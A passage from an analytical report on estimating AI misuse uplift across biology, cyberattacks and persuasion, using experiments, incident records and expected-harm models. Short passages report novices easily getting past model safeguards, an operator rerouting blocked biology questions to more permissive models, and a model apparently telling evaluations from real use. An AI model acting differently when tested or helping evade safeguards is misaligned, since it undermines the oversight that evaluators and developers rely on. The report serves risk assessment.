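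On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the novices did against the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models, which a typical beginner would lack.

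Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer AI can't explain the gap between their results. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because experts write the test questions, which therefore already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In one laboratory task the models often gave wrong answers, and the AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from text.

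One exception in the written study was a virology design task in which the researchers gave all the novices the key scientific paper. Those with AI scored slightly lower than those without (53 percent compared with 58). Zhang and colleagues think the paper had removed the need to search the literature. The result is shaky, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it fits the idea that AI mainly helps by supplying knowledge, which matters less if the attacker's main obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill.

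Safeguards were not much of an obstacle. About 90 percent of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

No comparable laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026. Anthropic instead tested whether one later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on tests run by people, which are slow to repeat. The review does not add to Hong and colleagues' findings on novice uplift.

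### A simulated company network

For the best-known test in cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The test shows how much of this work an attacker could hand over to an AI system, but it has no human participants or control group, so it doesn't measure uplift directly.

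AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version. The last column shows how far the true success rate could plausibly be from the observed one.

| Model | Runs finished | 95 percent interval |
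|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, earlier figure | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The earlier figure for GPT-5.5, 2 of 10, comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), which reported AISI's first results for the model. AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The newer version of Mythos Preview can't be the reason, because it is a different company's model. The two figures are consistent, since if GPT-5.5 finishes in a quarter of its attempts, ten runs are almost equally likely to produce two successes or three.

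Differences between models call for the same caution. If Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of at least six successes would appear by chance in about one in 90 comparisons, so the improvement is almost certainly real. The gap between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview would appear by chance in about one in five. For that pair, the average number of steps completed is more informative, at 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview.

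AISI's network is an easy target because the AI starts with access to it, nobody is defending it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the test as the best public proxy for this kind of capability but warns that it does not directly estimate how often real attacks succeed. If attackers get into one company network in 20 and AI then completes 60 percent of those attacks, the overall success rate is 3 percent, before counting any defences inside the network. The test may also understate what AI can do, because AISI limited the computing power for each run and expects more to improve the results.

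The cost of a run is useful evidence about ease. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far. At these prices, an attacker can afford to try repeatedly. If each run independently has a 30 percent chance of success, ten runs give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated runs help the attacker less in a defended network, because each failure may alert someone.

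Later results are mixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Mythos 5, released in June, as only a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI's own testers reported success against a hardened browser and operating system, so the two companies probably define "hardened" differently.

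### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, used four experiments with 6,923 participants to test whether AI can change people's minds. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

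The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters. The debaters chose the topics, had weeks of notice and paid time to prepare, and competed for cash prizes. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
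| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was about 2.7 times as persuasive as the survey workers but only 1.4 times as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its uplift therefore depends on who would otherwise do the persuading. A government with a trained staff gains less per conversation than a small group with only volunteers.

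AI's lead seems to come from how much information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could rarely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

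The experiments leave out volume uplift. The slowed-down AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater in a single conversation, so its success uplift over that debater was zero. But a campaign can run thousands of copies of the AI at once, and there are very few champion debaters, so the volume uplift could still be enormous.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This experiment is the most similar of the four to fraud because the persuader is trying to get money, but it differs in that the charity was real and a participant could lose no more than £1.

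Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading matters more for a campaign to change political opinion, which would have to time its messages carefully or keep repeating them, than for fraud, where victims need to believe the story only until they send the money.

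The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such attention is hard to get elsewhere, and that reaching people may matter more than persuading them.

### Comparing ease across domains

Ease has several components, and the experiments in each domain measure different ones. The laboratory trial provides the best evidence on skill, because beginners had to do physical work. The simulated network experiment gives a price and a success rate for each run, but provides little evidence about the skill of the person who gives the instructions. The persuasion experiments give the most precise estimates. They randomly assigned thousands of people and measured an outcome close to what a manipulator wants, but they cover only one step, because the researchers had already found people willing to listen.

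The results also don't share a scale. Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio is 0.79 in the laboratory trial and about 3.5 in the written one. For persuasion it is between 1.4 and 2.7, if AI working alone is treated as equivalent to a person using AI. It can't be calculated for the simulated network because that study had no human control group. Ranking these numbers would put written biology first, mainly because that study scored separate answers while the laboratory trial required a finished sequence. The ranking would therefore depend on the design of the tests as much as on the misuses themselves.

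Some results go out of date faster than others. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost eight months after their trial began. By then, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network that its predecessor had failed weeks before. Help with laboratory work may not improve at the same rate.

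The baseline also changes over time. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. As open-weight models catch up, restricting a closed model prevents less harm, so a developer has to repeat both the test and the comparison with the baseline.

Another difficulty is that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a blog commentary, cites analysis suggesting that Opus 4.6 can often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it doesn't mention this. A model that recognised a dangerous question as a test might help less than it would help a real attacker, leading researchers to underestimate the uplift. In a simulated network, it might attack more readily because no real company could be hurt. The commentary's author doubts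 that this has distorted the results much so far.

Artificial conditions can also bias a result in either direction. Hong and colleagues gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, but stopped them from asking anybody for help or studying at home. An evaluator can't correct for these differences with a single factor, because nobody has measured most of them.

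Small samples are easier to fix. AISI could repeat its test 100 times with GLM-5.2 for about $4,600, which would narrow the confidence interval around a 30 percent success rate from 58 percentage points to about 19. A laboratory trial with four times as many people would cost far more and take months. Researchers who can't afford one could make completion of the later steps their preset outcome, since more people reach them. They could also count how many attempts each person makes in the time allowed, which would give a rough measure of volume among people who have already decided to try.

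## Records of past attacks and of AI misuse

Analysts use records of real events to estimate how many people try to cause harm and how much damage they do, because experiments can't show either. These records include databases of terrorist attacks, histories of epidemics, crime statistics and AI companies' reports on customers who misused their models.

### Measured tails

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) studied a worldwide database of attacks from 1968 to 2006 and found that a Pareto distribution fitted the death tolls of attacks that killed at least 12 people. They report an exponent of 2.38 for the probability of exactly x deaths. The exponent for the probability of more than x deaths, α, is one lower, at 1.38.

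With that exponent, an attack that kills at least 12 people kills 44 on average, and about one in 450 kills more than 1,000. The database contains 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, so the fit implies a 26 percent chance that at least one of them would be as deadly as the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, for which the database records 2,749 deaths.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) made this estimate more carefully in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*. They resampled the record, fitted several kinds of curve to the tail and calculated the chance of at least one such event since 1968. Their estimates ranged from 11 to 35 percent, and were similar when they used only data up to 1998. The attack was nearly six times as deadly as any other in the data, but it was not wildly improbable given the rest of the record.

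Epidemics have heavier tails. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates α at about 0.6, based on 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people. *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (Marani and colleagues, 2021) uses records since 1600 and finds an exponent of 0.71 for intensity, defined as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. This exponent already describes the chance of exceeding a given intensity, so it needs no conversion.

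The longest records of cyber incidents cover stolen personal data rather than financial losses. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) estimated α at 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of identities lost per incident.

| Record | What it measures | α | Is the mean finite without a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | Deaths, from 12 upwards | 1.38 | Yes |
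| Epidemics, past 2,500 years | Deaths | About 0.6 | No |
| Epidemics since 1600 | Deaths relative to population and duration | 0.71 | No |
| Data breaches | Identities lost | 0.7 | No |

These figures suggest that the α of 1.1 assumed for the rarest attacks in earlier examples was not extreme. In the example of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, an α of 0.71 would raise the mean from about 780,000 deaths to about 8.9 million. The increase in annual risk estimated by the forecasters would then add more than 100,000 expected deaths a year instead of about 9,000.

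However, almost all the epidemics in these records were natural, so the records show how widely a disease can spread once it is circulating, but not whether an attacker could produce one that spreads as widely.

### Disputes over the fits

Even for terrorism, which has the best data, the exponent α is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.06 if we take the Pareto tail to start at 12 deaths. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) allows for uncertainty about the starting point and finds a standard error of about 0.2. This uncertainty matters little for attacks of a size already in the record but a lot for larger ones. With an α of 1.38, about one in 6 million attacks that kill at least 12 people would kill more than a million. Lowering or raising α by one standard error (0.2) changes this to one in 640,000 or one in 60 million.

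They also found that a lognormal distribution fitted the same attacks about as well as a Pareto. The two curves look alike over the range of the data, but the lognormal always has a finite mean and its tail eventually falls faster. There is a similar dispute about data breaches. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, concluded that breach sizes in the United States followed a lognormal distribution. To estimate the chance of an event 100 times larger than any on record, an evaluator has to choose a curve, and the data don't show which one is right.

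The value of α also depends on the unit of harm. A breach of 100 million accounts rarely costs 1,000 times as much as a breach of 100,000. If cost rises with the square root of the number of accounts, an α of 0.7 for accounts becomes 1.4 for money, and the mean is no longer infinite. Chen and Wang cite estimates of α below 1 for cyber losses, so an evaluator should check what those estimates measure before using them for money.

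Missing records of smaller events can make a tail look heavier than it is. Suppose 100 attacks exceed some minimum harm, and ten of them exceed ten times that minimum, so that α is 1. If historians record all ten large attacks but only half of the others, the record holds 55 attacks. Large ones now make up 18 percent, and α appears to be 0.74. Records of ancient epidemics probably have this bias, because chroniclers were more likely to write about a plague that emptied a city than one that killed a few hundred people. Analysts reduce the bias by fitting only events large enough that nearly all of them were recorded, but this leaves fewer events to fit.

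Upper limits are another source of disagreement. No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb don't take the infinite mean literally. They convert the death tolls to a scale with no maximum, fit the tail there and convert the result back, which gives a finite mean. As with capability C, the limit matters more when the tail is heavier. Lowering the limit on deaths from the world's population to a tenth of it reduces the mean by about 10% if α is 1.1, but by half if α is 0.71.

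### When AI changes who attacks

All these exponents describe past attackers and past diseases. AI could change them in either direction by changing who attacks. In the earlier example, ten of the 100 attacks were large. If AI helps novices carry out 100 more small attacks, the share of large attacks falls from 10 to 5 percent and α rises from 1 to 1.3. The tail looks lighter even though the number of large attacks hasn't changed. If AI instead helps experts carry out ten more large attacks, α falls to 0.74. Missing records produced the same figure, so an analyst who saw only the exponent couldn't tell whether large attacks had increased or records were missing. Tracking the number of events above a fixed size is safer.

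In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". The attacks of September 2001 killed almost six times as many people as the deadliest attack previously on record, so an analyst who had taken that record as the worst possible would have set the limit far too low. Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts of AI risk face a harder version of the problem, because they have not even imagined many of the events whose probabilities they need to estimate. *Dark Speculation* proposes identifying such events by systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios. This can keep an evaluator from leaving out a whole kind of attack, but an invented scenario provides no evidence about how often such an attack would happen.

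### The cost of cybercrime

Frequency is easier to measure for common crimes, but the loss totals still differ widely. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) give the worldwide estimate mentioned earlier, about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their central estimate is about 30 times the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2024.

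*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the worldwide cost of cyberattacks after reviewing 27 earlier estimates. It combines three independent sources: a survey of British businesses and a survey of individuals in the United States, both scaled up to the whole world, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

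Much of the gap between the FBI's total and the $500 billion worldwide estimate comes from counting different things. The FBI counts only losses that victims report to it, mostly in the United States. If the United States bears about a quarter of the worldwide cost, matching its share of the world economy, its part of the $500 billion would be $125 billion, or 7.5 times the reported losses. Unreported crime and defence spending would have to account for the rest. Neither total is simply correct, but an evaluator who used the FBI figure for the whole world would greatly underestimate common harms.

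The larger total can also mislead an evaluator who is estimating uplift, because defence spending may not rise in proportion to attacks. If AI makes successful attacks 10 percent more common, applying that increase to the total gives $50 billion of added harm a year (range $10 billion to $100 billion), but this assumes that companies also spend 10 percent more on defence. They might spend much more if the attacks frightened them, or nothing extra if their budgets were fixed. The evaluator should apply the uplift to losses and response costs, and estimate the change in defence spending separately.

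### What Anthropic reported

AI companies can see some misuse that never reaches the police. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table counts the case studies by area, excluding attempts by rival developers to copy Anthropic's model, Claude.

| Area | Cases | An outcome from the area |
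|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | One consultant built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards in Mali |
| Influence operations | 9 | Most of the content drew little or no real audience |
| Network intrusion | 6 | One person gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | A group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Biological research with possible weapons uses | 5 | Help ranged from clerical work to drafting a whole grant application |
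| Fraud | 1 | A network of dating apps drew at least 25,000 people into conversations in two weeks |

Weapons cases outnumber fraud cases by 11 to one among those Anthropic describes, but this doesn't show that weapons misuse is more common. Anthropic calls its cases the "most notable and novel" activity it has found and warns that they are not typical. If a company caught 1,000 ordinary scams and one rocket programme, it could reasonably report the rocket programme and perhaps one of the scams, because the other scams would add little new information.

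The cases also differ too much in size for a count of them to be useful. The dating-app operation used more than 4,700 invented personalities and sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. One of the influence operations consisted of a single person who produced posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50, and the posts never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers.

The biological cases are the hardest to classify. Anthropic says that the people involved were working scientists and that it does not claim they intended harm. In a separate search covering 30 days, it found about 35 research projects linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of them ordinary civilian science. These cases are evidence that such institutions want access to advanced models, but not that anyone was preparing an attack.

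### Volume, success and severity in the cases

The intrusion cases mainly suggest volume uplift. According to Anthropic, the attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails, with AI doing much of the work, and none depended on a wholly new technique. The company argues that this lowers the cost of each attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so less valuable targets become worth attacking. If that is right, AI would raise the number of successful intrusions without making the distribution of harm per intrusion heavier-tailed.

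In one case, however, an intruder broke into a software supplier and took data from thousands of its customers. AI helped the intruder understand the supplier's systems and export the data in bulk. If AI makes such attacks easier, losses from a single intrusion could also grow.

The influence cases show that volume alone can be a poor measure of harm. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The operations that reached the most people did so through radio and television stations that already had audiences. This is consistent with the persuasion experiments, in which AI was effective once someone had agreed to a conversation.

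Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm is caused with AI than without it, but it has no control group. When it says that an operation would previously have needed a team of skilled people, it is judging what the same attackers could have done without AI. That judgement may well be sound, particularly where one person ran many intrusions at once, but it doesn't give evaluators a ratio they could use in a formula.

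### A larger sample of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders used AI to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk user.

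Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues add these components instead of multiplying them, as a threat-vulnerability-consequence model does. They point out that multiplying gives zero if any component is missing, so a criminal who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding keeps such cases visible to investigators, but the score then measures how worrying an account is rather than its expected harm.

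The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of the rise, with no change in the true mix of users, if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier users relative to the others.

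Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques involved, and clumsy or brief attempts may have left less detail. The paper does not give the total number of accounts Anthropic banned, so an evaluator can't calculate how common this kind of misuse is among all users.

### Google and the public record

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines observations from Google's Gemini model with the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for victims. Mandiant can encounter attacks carried out with any company's model, or with none, so its work covers some attacks that Google couldn't see through Gemini alone. The report describes a shift from early experiments with AI to use on an industrial scale.

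Google said when announcing one of its threat reports that it had for the first time found an attacker with an exploit that it believed AI had helped develop for an unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. The case is evidence of what attackers can now prepare, but not of how many victims there would have been.

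Google published another account of misuse in September 2026. Capital FM (2026) reports that it included the case of a person who asked Gemini for a complete guide to making biological weapons. A single request like this shows interest, but it is little evidence of whether the person had the skill, money or materials to use an answer.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker doesn't depend on one developer's logs. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) used a June 2026 version with 1,498 incidents, 567 of them (38 percent) in the malicious actors category. The tracker rates the severity of each incident for ten kinds of harm. Giudici and colleagues found that these ratings were most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms.

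They suggest looking more closely at these categories when setting priorities. That is reasonable as a first screen, but the tracker's ratings only rank incidents, like the bands of a risk matrix, so their concentration cannot replace a tail exponent. The tracker also omits incidents that were never made public.

### What a blocked attempt reveals

A developer's reports cover only the misuse it detects among its own users. They miss the attackers who hide best and those who run open-weight models on their own computers. Developers also have an interest in showing that they catch misuse, which may affect the cases they choose to publish.

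Blocked attempts are some evidence of how many people want to cause harm, but they don't show what would have happened without the block. Most people who ask for help with a weapon might give up at the first practical obstacle, and most novices in the laboratory trial failed even with AI.

An attempt may continue after one company blocks it. In one of the biological cases, Anthropic blocked every exchange about a worrying grant application. The request came through a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to American models. The operator returned within days of a ban and set up the service to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

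Safeguards can still reduce the help an attacker gets. Another researcher, planning work on bird flu, used only Anthropic's weakest models because the stronger ones blocked the topic. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help, and much less help than a more capable model would have given.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues that the same cases settle whether anybody would try to misuse AI, and that the risks remain manageable because companies and governments are investing in safeguards and detection. The cases support the first claim well but the second less well, because a report on disrupted operations can't show how many others went unnoticed.

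### Does the absence of a catastrophe reassure?

Nobody appears to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with significant help from AI, although ChatGPT has been available for nearly four years. Some people find this reassuring because hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and somebody would probably have succeeded by now if AI made such attacks easy.

However, rare events are usually absent from short records. If the annual chance of such an attack were 5 percent, four years without one would be 81 percent likely. The absence would be surprising by the usual 5 percent standard only if the annual chance were above about 53 percent. The record of early models may also be a poor guide to current ones. If an evaluator counts only the 18 months since a model first matched top virologists on a written test, that threshold rises to about 86 percent. The record is therefore evidence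 against the view that a catastrophe was almost certain by now, but it barely helps to distinguish an annual chance of 1 percent from one of 10 percent.

Counting smaller attacks gives a stronger argument for reassurance. If no attack with significant help from AI had killed 12 or more people in those four years, then by the same 5 percent standard, AI-assisted attacks that deadly would happen at most about 0.75 times a year. If their severity followed the terrorism record, one in 450 would kill more than 1,000 people, so an attack on that scale would happen at most about once in 600 years.

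This bound assumes that investigators notice when an attacker has used AI. They may not, and a Hudson Institute essay on the Islamic State says that violent extremists have already used it to plan operations. More importantly, the bound assumes that small attacks precede large ones in the usual proportion. That is plausible for guns and bombs, but a contagious disease might cause either almost no deaths or a great many, so the absence of small attacks would be weak evidence against a large one.

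Terrorism specialists mostly expect AI to change terrorism gradually. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and lists propaganda and recruitment among the areas AI will affect most. The Hudson Institute essay rejects both predictions of pandemonium and naive optimism. It notes that tools that simplify planning are especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because both are highly decentralised.

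An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI developers should give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The terrorism record allows a rough test of this. Attacks that kill at least 12 people kill 44 on average, so AI would have to cause more than 27 extra such attacks a year to match the 1,200 expected deaths implied by the epidemic forecasts. The world had about 14 such attacks a year from 1968 to 2006, so AI would have to nearly triple that rate. Biology should therefore rank higher by expected deaths unless the epidemic forecasts are far too pessimistic. Conventional attacks could still deserve more testing than they get now, particularly if developers can easily restrict the relevant help.

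### Predictions that could separate the two views

People on each side of this argument can explain another year without a major attack, so they need to say in advance what would change their minds. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) takes a step in this direction by making nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. It also examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack.

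Predictions about how an attack will happen are mostly untestable until one does. Another year without an attack would neither confirm them nor show that the people who feel reassured are right. If an attack happens, investigators can learn whether the predictions covered the right mistakes, which would help developers choose safeguards.

Failed and foiled plots could provide an earlier test because they should be more common than successful attacks. Suppose one group expects police to uncover one serious AI-assisted plot a year, and another expects five. If police uncover two in total over the next two years, the result favours the lower forecast by more than 100 to one. The groups would have to agree beforehand on what counts as serious and as AI-assisted, and police would have to make the plots public. This would test only forecasts of the number of attempts. To estimate the chance of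 success, investigators would also need to record how far each plot got and what stopped it.

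## Models that estimate expected harm

An expected-harm model combines crime records, benchmark scores and expert judgement in one calculation, so evaluators can compare very different misuses by the harm AI adds to each.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The most detailed models so far deal with cybercrime. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine of them, in a project led by SaferAI. They worked in six steps:

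1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Divide the risk in each into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks whose scores indicate how much AI could help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different scores.
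6. Combine the estimates into a range of expected yearly losses.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into required steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. Experts judged how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had, and the model multiplied these probabilities.

The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. Experts imagined an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, then estimated each factor. They gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range.

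This takes a lot of work. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part answered twice, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

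The last step is Monte Carlo sampling, the repeated simulation mentioned earlier. In each run, the program picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using a single expert per run matters because mixing answers can break up one expert's consistently high estimates and lower the average. For example, if one expert thinks AI doubles each of three factors and another thinks it changes nothing, their average estimate of the uplift is 4.5 times, but mixing their answers at random would give only about 3.4 times.

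### What the nine scenarios showed

The table shows how expected harm changed with the best AI of October 2025, compared with no AI.

| Attackers, from least to most capable | Scenario | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hobbyists) | Phishing | Largest rise |
| 2 | Data theft | Rise |
| 2 | Selling access to victims' networks | Rise |
| 3 | Overloading websites | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware, small companies | Rise |
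| 3 | Ransomware, large companies | Fall |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Rise |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Rise |
| 5 (most capable states) | Espionage | Fall |

Seven of the nine scenarios therefore showed uplift, which did not vary consistently with the attackers' skill. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, because the simulated experts thought limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest would keep it low.

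Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios where they expected AI to help. Their phishing result also depends on hacking benchmarks, because they found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people.

The two falls may be partly an error. The simulated experts said that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues noticed that their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ones. Suppose the baseline for some loss has a best guess of $1 million and a range from zero to $20 million, and the estimate with AI has the same best guess but a range from zero to $3 million. With the type of curve the researchers fitted, the mean falls from $4 million to about $1.2 million. AI then appears to prevent most of the harm, even though the only change is that the second estimate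 leaves out the worst cases.

Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on the small-company ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70 percent lower, and the two groups' estimates of total uplift could differ by more than a factor of ten. A ranking that used human estimates for one misuse and simulated estimates for another could therefore reflect only who assessed each. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task.

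Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think the comparisons can help set priorities. The comparisons are also dated, because they were based on a best available Cybench score of 55 percent, and by July 2026 leading models could solve about 93 percent of the benchmark. The researchers also estimated that the risk would be significantly higher with an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

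### When the estimate misses the tail

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles extreme events poorly, because experts must estimate a mean with a range around it, and few people can intuitively judge how much rare disasters add to a mean. They suggest modelling the tail of the damage distribution separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a stated amount.

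The curves they fit to the estimates also have a maximum. Suppose an expert pictures individual attacks using capability C, the very rare attack in the earlier examples, and correctly says that losses start at $1 billion, are most often close to that, and stay below about $15 billion in 95 percent of cases. The fitted curve has a mean of $6.3 billion and a maximum of about $33 billion. If the tail exponent is 1.1, the true mean is $11 billion, and losses above $33 billion account for 70 percent of it.

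If the exponent is 1.02, the true mean is $51 billion, but an equally accurate answer from the expert raises the fitted mean to only $7.6 billion. The model's estimate would therefore reflect almost none of the change that moved C from last place to first.

### A total for one AI system

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a simpler model to estimate how much cybercrime a single AI system, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, would add if anyone could use it. For each kind of attack,

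added harm = (attempts × success × damage, with AI) − (attempts × success × damage, without AI)

The paper starts from the worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year discussed earlier and divides it among ten kinds of attack. It then makes assumptions about how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often they would succeed. For phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 percent more with it. If 12 percent of the 16 million extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, AI adds $19.2 billion a year.

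| Attackers | Kinds of attack | Harm a year without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | Phishing, common malware, payment fraud by email, ransomware against small companies | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled criminal groups | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| Most capable groups and states | Attacks on hardened targets, software suppliers and critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
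| Total | | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

Common, low-skill attacks make up 73 percent of the total, but this is weaker support for ranking them first than it looks, because the paper describes the share as a modelling choice. The figures for the ten kinds of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, and the assumptions about uplift are also judgements, or "priors".

A small change to these choices can reverse the ranking. Suppose half of the $260 billion came from attacks on large companies, and AI raised each group's harm by the same percentage as before. The total added harm would fall only to about $59 billion, but attacks on large companies would rank first with 57 percent of it, and common attacks would drop to 42 percent.

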